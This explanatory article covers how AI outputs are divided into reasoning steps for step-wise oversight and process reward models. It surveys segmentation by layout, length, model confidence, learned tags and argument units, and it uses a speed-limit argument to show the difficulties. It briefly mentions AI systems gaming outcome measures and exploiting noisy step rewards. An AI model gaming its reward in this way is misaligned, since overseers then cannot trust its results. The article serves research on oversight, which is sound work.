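# What counts as a reasoning step in writing, code, plans and dialogue

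## Why checking work step by step requires deciding what a step is

Step-wise oversight means supervising an AI system by judging the parts of its output, either as well as the final result or instead of it, much as a teacher marks each line of a pupil's working. The checker may be a person, another AI model or an ordinary computer program. A step is a stretch of output that the checker judges as one item.

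Most research on step-by-step checking concerns language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and usually write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question. A checker can look only at the answer or can read the reasoning too. Researchers automate both kinds of checking with reward models, which score another model's output. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), defines the two kinds of reward model as functions. An outcome reward model takes a problem $p$ and a whole response $\tau$ and returns one score, $r = R(p, \tau)$. A process reward model returns a score for every step, $r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$, based on the problem, that step and all the steps before it.

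Developers mostly use these scores to select answers. A model writes, say, a hundred solutions, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The scores can also filter training data or steer a search, so that the model abandons a half-finished solution once a step scores badly. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, they serve as the reward. Unlike a single overall score, step scores can also show a person where in a solution to look.

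The case for checking work step by step came partly from AI safety. The research organisation Ought argued in 2022 that supervising the process would help with long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, where nobody has an outcome to check against. It also argued that, in the longer run, this would guard against systems that learn to game their developers' outcome measures. But forecasts and policy papers are among the kinds of writing in which it is hardest to say where one step ends.

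The early experiments used mathematics instead. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school problems and found similar rates of wrong final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more feedback, about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Choosing among many candidate solutions, its process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of the test problems, beating both an outcome reward model and a majority vote. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 percent and the outcome model 63.8. The two large reward models were trained on different data, which makes them harder to compare, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same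 data for both.

Liu and colleagues find in their survey that process reward models are often better at selecting answers and guiding search, but not clearly better as a reward in reinforcement learning, where noisy step scores give a model more to exploit. But checking only the final answer can miss many errors. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by open models available at the time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5 percent of those for grade-school problems and 51.8 percent of those for the hardest set, which drew on olympiad-level problems.

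### Cutting an output into steps

Scoring an output step by step requires first dividing it into steps. An output of $L$ tokens has $L-1$ gaps between neighbouring tokens, and each gap either holds a boundary or does not, so there are $2^{L-1}$ ways to divide it. Four tokens can be divided in eight ways, and a 300-token answer, which is a few paragraphs long, in about $10^{90}$. A segmentation is one of these divisions, or the rule that picks it. Nearly all of the divisions are useless because they break words and phrases at random, but many sensible ones remain, and the token sequence alone does not determine which to use.

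Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, build the cut into their definition. For them a process reward model is a function that maps an output $y$ to a list of pairs, each a segment with its score:

$$f(y) = \big((y_{0:k_1}, r_0),\ (y_{k_1:k_2}, r_1),\ \dots,\ (y_{k_n:L}, r_n)\big)$$

The numbers $k_1, \dots, k_n$ are the boundaries. An outcome reward model is a process reward model with a single step, $f(y) = ((y, r))$, and no boundaries inside the output. The two kinds of model therefore differ in granularity, meaning the size of the steps, and many intermediate sizes are possible. The definition also makes the division into steps part of the reward model, so two reward models can divide the same text into different steps, regardless of how they score it.

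Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to one question and gives each answer a single outcome score. In their main theorem, Sullivan and Koller proved that, under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to training with a process reward model whose step boundaries fall wherever the sampled answers stop sharing the same opening. If three answers begin with the tokens JKL, and two of those continue with NQ before diverging, then the answer JKLNQST has the steps JKL, NQ and ST. A different sample of answers would divide the same answer in other places.

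Most projects use a simpler definition. In *TRACES*, a method for stopping a model's reasoning early, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) choose a delimiter, such as a line break, and treat the text between one delimiter and the next as a step. They concede that defining a reasoning step is "a non-trivial problem" and that definitions vary with the model, the task and the aim of the research.

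How a solution is divided into steps can change its score. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps is correct. If a checker gives every step 0.98, the same solution scores 0.90 when divided into five steps and 0.67 when divided into twenty. A perfectly calibrated checker would produce the same score either way, because it would give a step four times as long only about 0.92, but real checkers aren't guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated.

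### The first error and the prefix

Once a solution has been divided into steps, someone still has to define what makes a step wrong. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues use the example of a solution that concludes $x = 2$ when it should be $x = 3$, then applies the rules of algebra correctly to the wrong number in every later line. Reasonable people could label those later lines correct because the algebra is valid, or wrong because they don't help solve the problem.

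The usual remedy is the first-error convention, in which the checker looks for the earliest wrong step and leaves everything after it unlabelled. The only output required in *ProcessBench* is the position of that step, or −1 if every step is correct. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first mistake, both to limit labelling costs and to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Under this convention, both methods reveal that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only its location.

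The same idea is tidier when correctness is assigned to prefixes, where a prefix is everything in an output up to the end of a given step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. They set $y_t = 1$ if the prefix ending at step $t$ contains an error and $y_t = 0$ if it does not. Adding more text cannot remove an error from a prefix, so once the label becomes 1 it stays 1 ($y_{t+1} \ge y_t$), and the first step labelled 1 is the first error. In principle, every segmentation therefore gives the same verdict on the complete output, and the choice of segmentation affects only how precisely the checker can locate the error.

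Other researchers score a partial solution by its chance of reaching a correct final answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of step $t$ as $q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, s_{\le t})$, where $x$ is the problem and $s_{\le t}$ are the steps so far. Researchers estimate this probability by letting a model finish the solution many times from that point and counting the successes. A correct step may score low if the model usually fails at what comes next, and a mistake may barely lower the score if the model usually recovers. Jia and colleagues object that such a score depends on later steps, which makes the actual mistake hard to find. The method also requires a final answer that someone can mark right or wrong, which an essay doesn't have.

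The first-error convention works poorly when a model notices its own mistake, because a successful correction gets no credit if the labels can never return to 0. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore counts a later step as wrong if it builds on the mistake, and as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, accepts a later step if it only restates the reasoning so far, but marks it wrong if it uses the earlier error to reach a conclusion. Rules like these recover information that the first-error convention discards, but they require the checker to decide which steps depend on which.

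### From lines of mathematics to other work

Lightman and colleagues could treat each line as a step because, before collecting any labels, they trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. A labeler who saw "So 5x = 2(3x-7)" followed by "So 5x = 6x - 14" could judge the second line by looking at the first. A line of algebra makes one claim, and the support for that claim nearly always comes just before it. Lightman and colleagues said it was unknown how far their results would hold outside mathematics.

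When Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from many models for *ProcessBench*, they found that even mathematics solutions were not divided consistently. Some models split their work into short, logically incomplete pieces, while others put several steps in one long paragraph. The researchers had to use a language model to redo the paragraph breaks before human experts could apply one standard.

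Code is harder to divide into steps because its parts nest inside one another. A reader can't judge the opening line of a loop before seeing what the loop does. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) says that judging every line adds noise and breaks up the syntax, while judging whole functions loses the detail that made step scores attractive. It adds that the field has no principled method for finding where a "logical thought" begins and ends.

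Plans that an AI agent carries out raise a different difficulty, because their steps act on the world. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats each message from the agent, including any tool call, as one step. The paper states that its notions of correctness and error differ from those in mathematics. An agent that does not know its surroundings has to try things, and a search that finds nothing may still have been sensible, so the paper adds a neutral label for exploration. Some mistakes, such as deleting a file or emailing the wrong person, also cannot be undone by a later step.

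Dialogue adds errors of omission. In one conversation from the same benchmark, the agent accepts a user's claim without using a tool to verify it. The error is the missing check, so a reader looking for a false statement in the agent's messages may well find none.

An essay often states its conclusion in the first paragraph and gives the evidence several pages later. If each step must follow from what came before, a good opening thesis fails because nothing comes before it.

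### A short argument with two errors

Three sentences are enough to show the problem in ordinary prose:

> The city cut its speed limit in 2022. Road deaths then fell from 50 to 40, a drop of 25 percent. So the new limit saved ten lives.

One error is in the second sentence, since ten fewer deaths out of 50 is a drop of 20 percent, not 25. The other is in the connection between the sentences. Deaths fell after the limit changed, but nothing here shows that they fell because of it. Traffic may have decreased, cars may have become safer, or 2021 may have been a bad year.

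Suppose a checker tests whether each sentence is true on its own. City records confirm the first, and arithmetic alone shows that the second is false. The checker can't look up the third, that the new limit saved ten lives, and it might even be true. The problem is the word "So", which presents the third sentence as a consequence of the other two. Checking that sentence in isolation can't show whether it follows from them. The checker therefore finds the wrong percentage but misses that the causal claim is unsupported, or at most reports that it could not verify the last sentence. If the figure were corrected to 20 percent, no demonstrably false sentence would remain, but the argument would be as weak as before.

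A checker that applies the other half of Jia and colleagues' definition, and tests whether the third sentence follows from its prefix, catches the leap. But under the first-error convention, the checker would have stopped at the second sentence and left the leap unlabelled. The leap matters far more than the wrong percentage to anyone setting speed limits, and it doesn't depend on that percentage, because the ten lives come from subtracting 40 from 50.

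Dividing the text differently changes the result. A boundary at the comma isolates "a drop of 25 percent" and locates the arithmetic error exactly, but it doesn't make the causal leap any easier to see. If all three sentences are treated as one step, that step contains both errors, but the checker has only one score in which to report them.

Researchers have taken four broad views of what a step should be. Some divide the work by a mechanical rule, such as by line, by a fixed length of text or wherever the model's uncertainty rises. Others treat each claim or inference as a step. A third group uses the parts the work already has, such as functions, sections, actions or turns in a conversation. A fourth holds that open-ended work is better judged as a whole. They disagree about whether independent readers find the same boundaries, how much reasoning one step may leave out, whether checking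 smaller steps catches more errors, and whether an error can be traced to a single step.

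## Cutting by layout, length or the model's own confidence

The simplest of the four views is that a program can place the boundaries between steps without anyone first deciding what the text means or what counts as a claim or an inference. A mechanical rule takes little compute to run on millions of outputs, and it always divides the same output into the same steps. A person or a model then has to label every step, which takes more work, so developers have good reason to keep the cutting simple.

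Supporters of this view disagree about what the program should look at. It can use the text's layout, punctuation, wording or length, or it can use the model's own behaviour, on the theory that a step ends where the model could easily have continued differently.

### Blank lines, sentences, marker words and fixed lengths

The case for cutting at blank lines is that models already divide their reasoning into paragraphs, and a new paragraph usually means a new thought. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this. They listed seventeen kinds of mental process, such as deducing a result, guessing at a pattern, restating earlier findings and looking for mistakes. They then split mathematical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, at its blank lines and labelled each of the 277,534 pieces with every kind of process it contained. Of these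 paragraphs, 82.2 percent contained one kind, about 16 percent contained two, and 2 percent contained more.

Chen and colleagues also tried cutting at sentence ends, on 100 randomly chosen solutions. The share of pieces containing only one kind of process rose from 73.2 percent with paragraphs to 89.0 percent with sentences. (The 73.2 percent is for this sample, whose paragraphs were more mixed than those in the whole collection.) But the average number of pieces per solution rose from 111.7 to 182.3, which meant paying for 1.63 times as many labels. The overall mix of processes stayed much the same, and they concluded that paragraphs were a practical compromise between coherence and cost.

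A language model assigned most of the labels. Its agreement with experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.811 over all labels. Agreement fell to 0.594 when each kind of process counted equally, because the model did worse on the rare kinds.

The test also can't show that a piece is too small, only that it is too big because it contains two kinds of thinking. Cutting more finely almost always raises the share of pieces with only one kind of thinking. Cutting after every word would bring that share close to 100 percent, but a checker couldn't judge any of the pieces. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 writes that two conditions must hold and then puts each condition in its own paragraph, so a single statement becomes three steps, the first of which doesn't say what the conditions are.

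Blank lines break up mathematics in much the same way. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that small models tend to put a blank line before and after every equation. In one solution, "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" was one step, and the equation it introduced was the next. They also found that most open models that reason at length before answering produce more than 150 steps per solution when split at blank lines, each about 30 tokens long.

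Words can mark a boundary where the layout does not. *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cuts a model's reasoning at phrases such as "First", which continues a line of thought, "Therefore", which sums one up, and "Wait", which usually opens a check or a change of direction. It merges very short segments with their neighbours, but never merges a segment that begins with "Wait" into the one before it, because such segments often repeat work and the method aims to train models to repeat less.

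To test whether the resulting steps were useful, Nie and colleagues had three language models label each one essential or redundant. They then examined the solving model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens it draws on as it writes. In the best head, the essential step received more attention than the redundant one in about 95 percent of pairs. That is a good result for such a crude rule, but the questions were easy, and the researchers kept only the steps on which all three labelling models agreed. This probably excluded steps that mixed useful and useless work more often than others.

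A marker rule would do well on the speed-limit argument because it would cut at "So", where the unsupported causal claim begins. But if the writer deleted that word, the sentence "The new limit saved ten lives" would still imply the same thing, and the rule would miss the claim.

#### What happens when the chunks ignore meaning

Cutting by length seems the least promising rule of all, since a token count has nothing to do with reasoning. Yet it won the most direct comparison of these rules, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to train a model to reason more briefly without losing accuracy, which meant finding out which parts of a solution it could do without. After each step $s_k$ they measured how probable the model considered the correct answer $a^*$:

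$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\log p_\theta(a^* \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model, and $|a^*|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. The gain from a step is $g_k = \ell_k - \ell_{k-1}$. When a solution is longer than the typical correct solution to the same problem, the training method divides a penalty among its steps in proportion to $\exp(-g_k/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how uneven the split is. So steps that brought the model no closer to the answer receive most of the penalty.

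Li and colleagues trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) using four ways of cutting. The table gives its accuracy in percent and its average response length in tokens on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME25, a harder American exam with 30 problems.

| Rule for cutting | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 length | AIME25 accuracy | AIME25 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence ends | 79.3 | 1,319 | 21.3 | 4,128 |
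| Line breaks | 84.4 | 1,450 | 22.5 | 4,307 |
| Marker words | 85.7 | 1,788 | 23.3 | 5,306 |
| Chunks of about 350 tokens | 86.5 | 1,597 | 23.3 | 4,627 |

Splitting by sentence did clearly worse on MATH-500. This is probably because a sentence that sets up a calculation barely changes the probability of the answer until the calculation is finished, so it looks dispensable and is wrongly penalized. Chunks much smaller than 350 tokens had the same problem, while much larger ones mixed useful and useless reasoning.

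The other differences are small. On AIME25, with 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, line breaks and token chunks differed by about four correct answers out of 480. Marker words tied with token chunks on AIME25 and came within a point on MATH-500, though with longer responses. The models trained on sentences and line breaks also wrote the shortest responses, so some of their lost accuracy may come from heavier compression rather than badly placed boundaries. The winning token-chunk rule also depended partly on layout, because each chunk continued past 350 tokens to the next line break.

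Chunks like these still carry information. In 570 correct solutions, Li and colleagues deleted one late chunk and had the model continue without it. Deleting a chunk with a high gain lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, a random chunk by 5.5, and a chunk with a low gain by 1.3. A boundary in roughly the right place therefore seems good enough for deciding what to keep. Finding mistakes is harder, because a 350-token chunk could hold the whole speed-limit argument several times over, and a reader couldn't tell from a low score whether the fault was the percentage or the causal claim.

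#### One rule, different models

A layout rule also depends on the formatting habits of the model that wrote the text. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, found this while trying to reproduce an earlier result, under a plan registered before the main experiments. The earlier result was that solutions are more often correct when the model's uncertainty about the answer never rises from one step to the next. To measure uncertainty, the researcher has the model finish the solution five times from the end of each step and calculates how much the five answers disagree. The measure is entropy, which is zero when all five are the same. The result held up well for the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose solutions with no rise in uncertainty were more accurate than the others by 9.6 points on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and by 27.5 points on MATH-500.

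Cochran planned to cut solutions at blank lines and drop any with fewer than two usable steps, since a single point has no trend. The share dropped ranged from 0.0 percent for a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to 14.0 percent for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, or 185 of 1,319 problems. Solutions were dropped because the prompt called for each step on its own line, while the splitter cut only at blank lines. Mistral often followed the prompt exactly, and the splitter then treated its entire solution as one step. In a closer check of 100 Mistral solutions, 14 had been dropped under the blank-line rule, and all 14 would have had at least two steps if the splitter had cut at single line breaks.

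The solutions that stayed in the study had a similar problem. Mistral's typical solution had two steps under the blank-line rule and eight under the single-line rule, and Qwen's had seven and twenty-five. A solution with few steps gives the disagreement few chances to rise, so the choice of rule affects the result as well as the sample size. Mistral passed the test on 69.3 percent of GSM8K problems and Qwen on 56.3 percent, although Mistral got far fewer of them right. Cochran attributes part of that difference to the shorter sequences of steps and calls the mismatch a defect in the protocol. The planned comparison of the two rules has not been done, so the paper does not settle which is better.

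This mistake is easy to make, and most projects that cut at blank lines would not notice it, because a splitter that returns a long solution as a single step does not raise an error. Anyone comparing models with a layout rule should at least report how many steps the rule produces for each model.

### Cutting where the model was unsure

Suppose a model has to expand $2(3x-7)$. After $6x-$, it might write 14 or, by mistake, 7, and this choice comes in the middle of a line. A checker that gives scores only at line ends can't intervene when the choice is made, and it may give many of its scores to lines where nothing was in doubt. This is the best argument for taking boundaries from the model's behaviour. The boundaries that Sullivan and Koller found hidden in GRPO follow the same idea, since they fall where several sampled answers diverge. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looks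 for the places where a single answer might have gone differently.

The method starts from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. Liu and colleagues sample thirty solutions to each training problem and record, for every token $s_i$ in them, the probability that the model $\pi$ gave to that token:

$$c_i = p(s_i \mid \pi, q, s_{<i})$$

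Here $q$ is the question and $s_{<i}$ is everything written so far. They call $c_i$ the model's confidence. They pool these values over all the solutions and set a threshold $\tau$ so that 2 percent of the tokens fall below it. Each of those tokens marks a boundary. A 300-token solution gets six boundaries on average, but one where the model's confidence stays high may get none. The 2 percent setting has a loose basis. It comes from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which the paper cites for the idea that deep thinking makes up 2 percent of human thought.

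The paper describes an uncertain token both as the start of a new step and as the end of the old one. This matters because a step's label can reflect what the model chose only if the step includes the uncertain token. Ending the old step with that token fits the rest of the method better.

To label the steps, the model then completes the solution eight times from each boundary. A step gets a 1 if at least one completion is correct and a 0 otherwise. For mathematics, correct means a matching final answer, and for code it means passing every test. A process reward model then learns to predict these labels from the text up to the boundary. The labelling rule is lenient. If the model recovers from a certain mistake one time in five, the step containing it still gets a 1 about 83 percent of the time, since $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$.

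The trained reward model can guide another model as it writes. Whenever the probability of the writing model's most likely next token falls below the threshold, the reward model scores the leading candidates and picks one. With the better of the paper's two mathematics reward models, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77.1 to 79.5 percent for one writing model and from 81.8 to 83.5 percent for another. On MATH-500, their accuracy rose from 25.0 to 28.6 percent and from 38.8 to 42.0 percent. Two earlier reward models, which normally score at line breaks, slightly lowered both writing models' accuracy on GSM8K when used this way and had mixed results on MATH-500. This is consistent with training at line ends having left them less able to score choices in the middle of a line.

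AdaptiveStep's better reward model also beat the two earlier ones at picking the best of many finished solutions in three of four comparisons, and producing its training data took less than 70 percent of the resources. But the models differed in their training data, the number of completions used for each label and, in some comparisons, the base model. Liu and colleagues did not train a second reward model on the same solutions cut at line breaks, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the boundaries.

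The evidence for code is more limited. Guided writing raised the share of solved problems from 26.3 to 28.0 percent on a LeetCode test set, which is three more problems out of 175, and from 19.2 to 19.9 percent on LiveCodeBench. The step-wise model was better than an outcome reward model at picking finished programs as the number of candidates grew, but the paper has no comparison with scoring line by line. The method does need fewer labels than labeling every line, since AdaptiveStep divides its solutions into 5.69 steps on average, while the average program in the training set has 14.4 lines. Its steps are therefore coarser than lines of code, although the survey by Zheng and colleagues describes the method as dividing reasoning into finer steps.

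#### Does it matter where the scores are taken?

One of the paper's experiments casts doubt on how much the boundaries matter. Liu and colleagues had their trained reward models score solutions at five random positions instead of at the uncertain tokens. The better model picked a correct solution out of 64 candidates in 90.22 percent of cases with random positions and 90.45 percent with the uncertain tokens. The weaker model did better with random positions, at 86.96 percent against 85.82 percent.

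Liu and colleagues present this as a strength because it shows that the reward model works at positions it was not trained on. It also means that careful placement made almost no difference during scoring, at least for choosing between finished solutions. This is not very surprising, because a score at any position takes in the whole prefix. A late score can therefore reflect an early mistake just as well at a random token as at an uncertain one. Placement could still matter during training or for guiding a model as it writes, but this experiment tested neither.

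#### A choice of words or a choice of reasoning

A low probability shows that the model could have written a different token, but not that a different token would have changed the argument. If a model splits its probability evenly among "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore", each gets about 0.25, and the figure is low only because the model has several synonyms to choose from.

Liu and colleagues counted which tokens fell below the threshold, and their counts support both readings. In mathematics, tokens inside formulas made up 3.85 percent of the text but 21.03 percent of the uncertain tokens, as one would expect if uncertainty tracked reasoning. But conjunctions were the largest group, at 29 percent of the uncertain tokens. They interpret this as a sign that models find transitions between thoughts difficult. Some transitions surely are difficult, since "but" and "so" lead to different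 arguments. However, the counts can't distinguish those cases from ones where the model was choosing between two words with the same meaning.

For code, the paper reports that about 80 percent of the uncertain tokens were in comments, the notes that a programmer writes for human readers. That is only slightly more than comments' share of all tokens, which was 74 percent by the paper's detailed count. The paper instead uses 19 percent in its comparison, which is close to comments' share of lines, about 20 percent. This correction doesn't affect a second finding, that 91 percent of the uncertain comments planned the lines to come and 9 percent explained lines already written. A plan in a comment is a sensible place for a boundary, because a programmer who changes the plan will write different code.

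Other methods measure uncertainty by entropy. The survey by Zheng and colleagues lists one of them, EDU-PRM, which uses it to concentrate training on ambiguous or difficult steps. The entropy of the next token is

$$H_i = -\sum_v p(v \mid \pi, q, s_{<i}) \log p(v \mid \pi, q, s_{<i})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. It is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token dominates. AdaptiveStep's confidence can come out differently, because it looks only at the token that the model actually wrote. If the model gives "so" a probability of 0.95 and random sampling happens to pick "thus" at 0.01, AdaptiveStep sees very low confidence where the entropy is low and the model had hardly any doubt. Entropy removes that kind of false alarm, but it still rises when the probability is spread over four synonyms.

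Synonyms don't affect the entropy in Cochran's study, because it compares final answers. Five continuations that use different words but reach the same answer have an entropy of zero. However, someone must first choose the boundaries where the entropy is measured, and the task must have a short final answer to compare.

Cutting by confidence can also miss a boundary at a mistake, because a model can be confident when it is wrong. Many models would write "So the new limit saved ten lives" with high confidence, since the sentence reads naturally after the two before it. AdaptiveStep would then fold this causal leap into a longer step, whereas even a plain sentence splitter would make it a separate step.

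Boundaries of this kind also depend on the model as much as on the text. Liu and colleagues repeated their count on mathematics written by a second model. In the first model's solutions, line breaks made up 3.85 percent of all tokens but only 2.70 percent of the uncertain ones, so they were less likely to be uncertain than the average token. In the second model's solutions, they made up 2.47 percent of all tokens and 6.69 percent of the uncertain ones, so they were nearly three times as likely to be uncertain as the average token. One of the paper's arguments against cutting at line breaks is that models are especially confident there, but this was true of only one of the two models. Text written by a person has no record of the writer's confidence. A model could read the text and assign probabilities to it, but these would show where the model gave the wording a low probability, not where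 the author had a decision to make.

### Teaching a model to mark its own steps

In StepWiser, the method in Xiong and colleagues' paper, the model learns to put a tag at the beginning and end of each step as it writes. Its uncertainty doesn't affect where the tags go.

The training examples come from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which receives a set of correct solutions and three rules for dividing them into chunks. Each chunk should serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation or doing a calculation. Its lines should form an unbroken train of thought. A new chunk should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as going from solving for a variable to checking the result. Xiong and colleagues discard any division that alters the original text and train the smaller writing model on the rest.

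The tags did not make the models worse at mathematics. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 44.2 percent before this training and 44.7 percent after it, and the 7-billion version scored 73.3 percent both times. Cutting at blank lines produced an average of 9.6 steps for the smaller model and 9.9 for the larger, while the tags produced 6.0 and 6.8. Having fewer steps considerably reduces the labelling work, which still took about two weeks on eight high-end processors for the larger model.

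#### Comparing the chances before and after a chunk

To label a chunk, Xiong and colleagues estimate how much it helped. They have the model complete the solution 16 times from the end of the chunk and take the fraction of correct answers, $\hat{Q}_i$. The previous chunk has its own fraction, $\hat{Q}_{i-1}$, so the two numbers give the chance of success after this chunk and before it. The paper tests three labelling rules. The first ignores the change and calls a chunk good if $\hat{Q}_i > 0$, meaning that at least one completion succeeded. The second calls it good if

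$$\frac{\hat{Q}_i}{\hat{Q}_{i-1}} > \gamma$$

with $\gamma$ set to 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. The third adds a bonus or a penalty for the change to the success rate itself.

The paper argues for looking at the change because the first rule can't distinguish a chunk that raises the chance of success from 10 to 50 percent from one that lowers it from 60 to 55. With these values of $\gamma$, the ratio rule also counts both chunks as good, since a fall from 60 to 55 is a ratio of 0.92. The rules disagree about larger falls, such as a chunk that cuts the chance from 60 to 30 percent, which is good by the first rule and bad by the ratio rule. On the whole, the rules that used the change produced better judges, most clearly with the larger model.

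A label that depends on a ratio also depends on where the chunk boundaries are. Suppose a muddled passage gradually lowers the number of successful completions from 10 out of 16 to 7. Treated as one chunk, the passage has a ratio of 0.7 and fails the 0.8 threshold. If it is split into three chunks that lower the number from 10 to 9, from 9 to 8 and from 8 to 7, the ratios are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, and all three chunks pass. If the chunks are small enough, a gradual decline may never produce a bad label.

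#### The comparison with blank lines

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues trained judges for both kinds of steps. The writing models started from the same base model. They tested how well the judges found first errors in ProcessBench. One type of judge was a classifier, trained in the usual way to output a verdict immediately. The other was trained by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of the chunk before giving its verdict.

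The choice of boundaries made almost no difference for the classifiers. Their average score was 27.5 with blank lines and 27.2 with learned chunks under the first labelling rule, and 23.9 and 24.1 under the ratio rule. For the judges that wrote an analysis, learned chunks raised the score from 32.4 to 36.1 under the first rule and from 31.0 to 36.2 under the ratio rule. Nearly all of the gain under the ratio rule came from harder problems. The score rose from 17.3 to 26.3 on an olympiad-level set, but only from 46.3 to 46.9 on grade-school problems.

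Xiong and colleagues suggest that cutting at blank lines fills the training data with uninformative steps, and that reinforcement learning suffers more from such noise. A step such as "we have:" may also contain too little for a judge that has to write an analysis. The result is the best evidence so far that more meaningful boundaries make a better checker, though it comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model working on mathematics. The judge's own training had a larger effect. With the same learned chunks and ratio rule, replacing the classifier with the judge that wrote an analysis raised the score by 12 points, more than twice the gain from replacing blank lines with learned chunks. The test may also slightly favour the learned chunks, because the ProcessBench team had used a language model to redo the paragraph breaks in its solutions.

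Learned boundaries also help while the model is writing. The model tags each chunk as it finishes, so a judge can read the chunk immediately, reject it and have the model try again from the same point, up to five times. Across two sets of math problems, this raised average accuracy from 31.2 to 36.9 percent for the smaller model and from 57.4 to 63.3 percent for the larger one.

StepWiser is automatic once it is running, but it still depends on what the text means. The method uses Llama-3.1-70B to identify what has "one purpose" and what begins "a new phase", and Xiong and colleagues report no check of the results against human readers. Llama also divided only solutions with correct answers, in which the phases probably follow one another in good order. Many of the solutions the judge evaluates have gone wrong. In these, a model may change its aim halfway through a calculation or verify a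 result it never derived, and the training examples included few such cases to show where the boundaries should go.

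## One claim or one inference at a time: units of argument

A step can be defined by its content, as the smallest piece that can be true, false or justified. The best argument for this definition is that a checker can't mark a step such as "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" right or wrong, because it doesn't assert anything. Steps defined this way also shouldn't depend on formatting or on a model's confidence, since moving a line break doesn't turn one claim into two.

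People who hold this view differ over whether the piece should be a claim or an inference. A claim is a statement that is true or false. An inference is a move from one or more statements to another, and it can be bad even when every statement is true. "Paris is in France, so seven is a prime number" contains two true claims but a bad inference.

Systems that check reasoning by program usually combine a claim and the inference that supports it in one step. In *VeryTrace* (2026), a step takes a set of premises and produces one claim, and each premise must be a given fact, an assumption or a claim from an earlier step. Every step also has a type, which determines how the program checks it. If the step is a calculation, for example, the program redoes it. *LogicTrack* (2026) requires a model to state the context it is using, an explanation and a new conclusion. A second model translates these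 into formal logic, and the system checks whether the conclusion follows.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses a looser rule in a prompt for rewriting solutions. Each step should contain one calculation, one factual claim or one logical deduction. By that rule, "The city cut its speed limit in 2022" is a step, although it is not an inference.

These systems can specify the form a model's reasoning should take, but ordinary prose doesn't come in that form. Most work on how to divide prose comes from linguistics and the study of argument.

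### Discourse units and argument units

Rhetorical Structure Theory, which Mann and Thompson developed in the 1980s, divides a text into elementary discourse units. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes these as clause-like spans joined by relations such as elaboration, contrast and cause. In most relations, one unit carries the essential content and the other adds to it. Joined units combine with their neighbours until the whole text forms a single tree.

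Discourse units cover everything in a text, including clauses that only set the scene, and many of the relations between them have nothing to do with justification. In the speed-limit argument, "then" means that the deaths fell after the city cut the limit. A discourse tree would record that order, which is correct, but the argument's error is elsewhere.

In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2016) had annotators mark three kinds of unit in student essays. A major claim states the writer's standpoint, a claim argues for or against that standpoint, and a premise gives a reason for or against a claim or another premise. The annotators then linked each premise to its target with a support or attack relation. In a sample essay on cloning, one sentence contains two premises joined by "since". The premise that doctors can grow organs from a patient's own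 stem cells supports the premise that such organs will match the patient perfectly, which in turn supports the claim that cloning will help people who need transplants.

Unlike the steps in a segmentation, argument units don't add up to the whole text. Stab and Gurevych leave out sentences that only introduce the topic, as well as linking words such as "since" and "therefore". Trautmann, Daxenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification*, collected 8,000 sentences from the web on eight controversial topics and found arguments in 4,500 of them. About 30 percent of the text in those sentences lay outside any argument unit. Some sentences made two or more arguments, occasionally one on each side, so the 4,500 sentences contained 4,973 units.

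An argument tree also doesn't have to follow the order of the page, so it can handle an essay that opens with its conclusion. The major claim is the root of the tree, and its support can come several pages later. But a checker may have to read to the end before it can judge the first paragraph, which makes it hard to intervene while a model is still writing. Stab and Gurevych had their annotators read each essay in full before marking anything.

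### Judging a statement and judging a link

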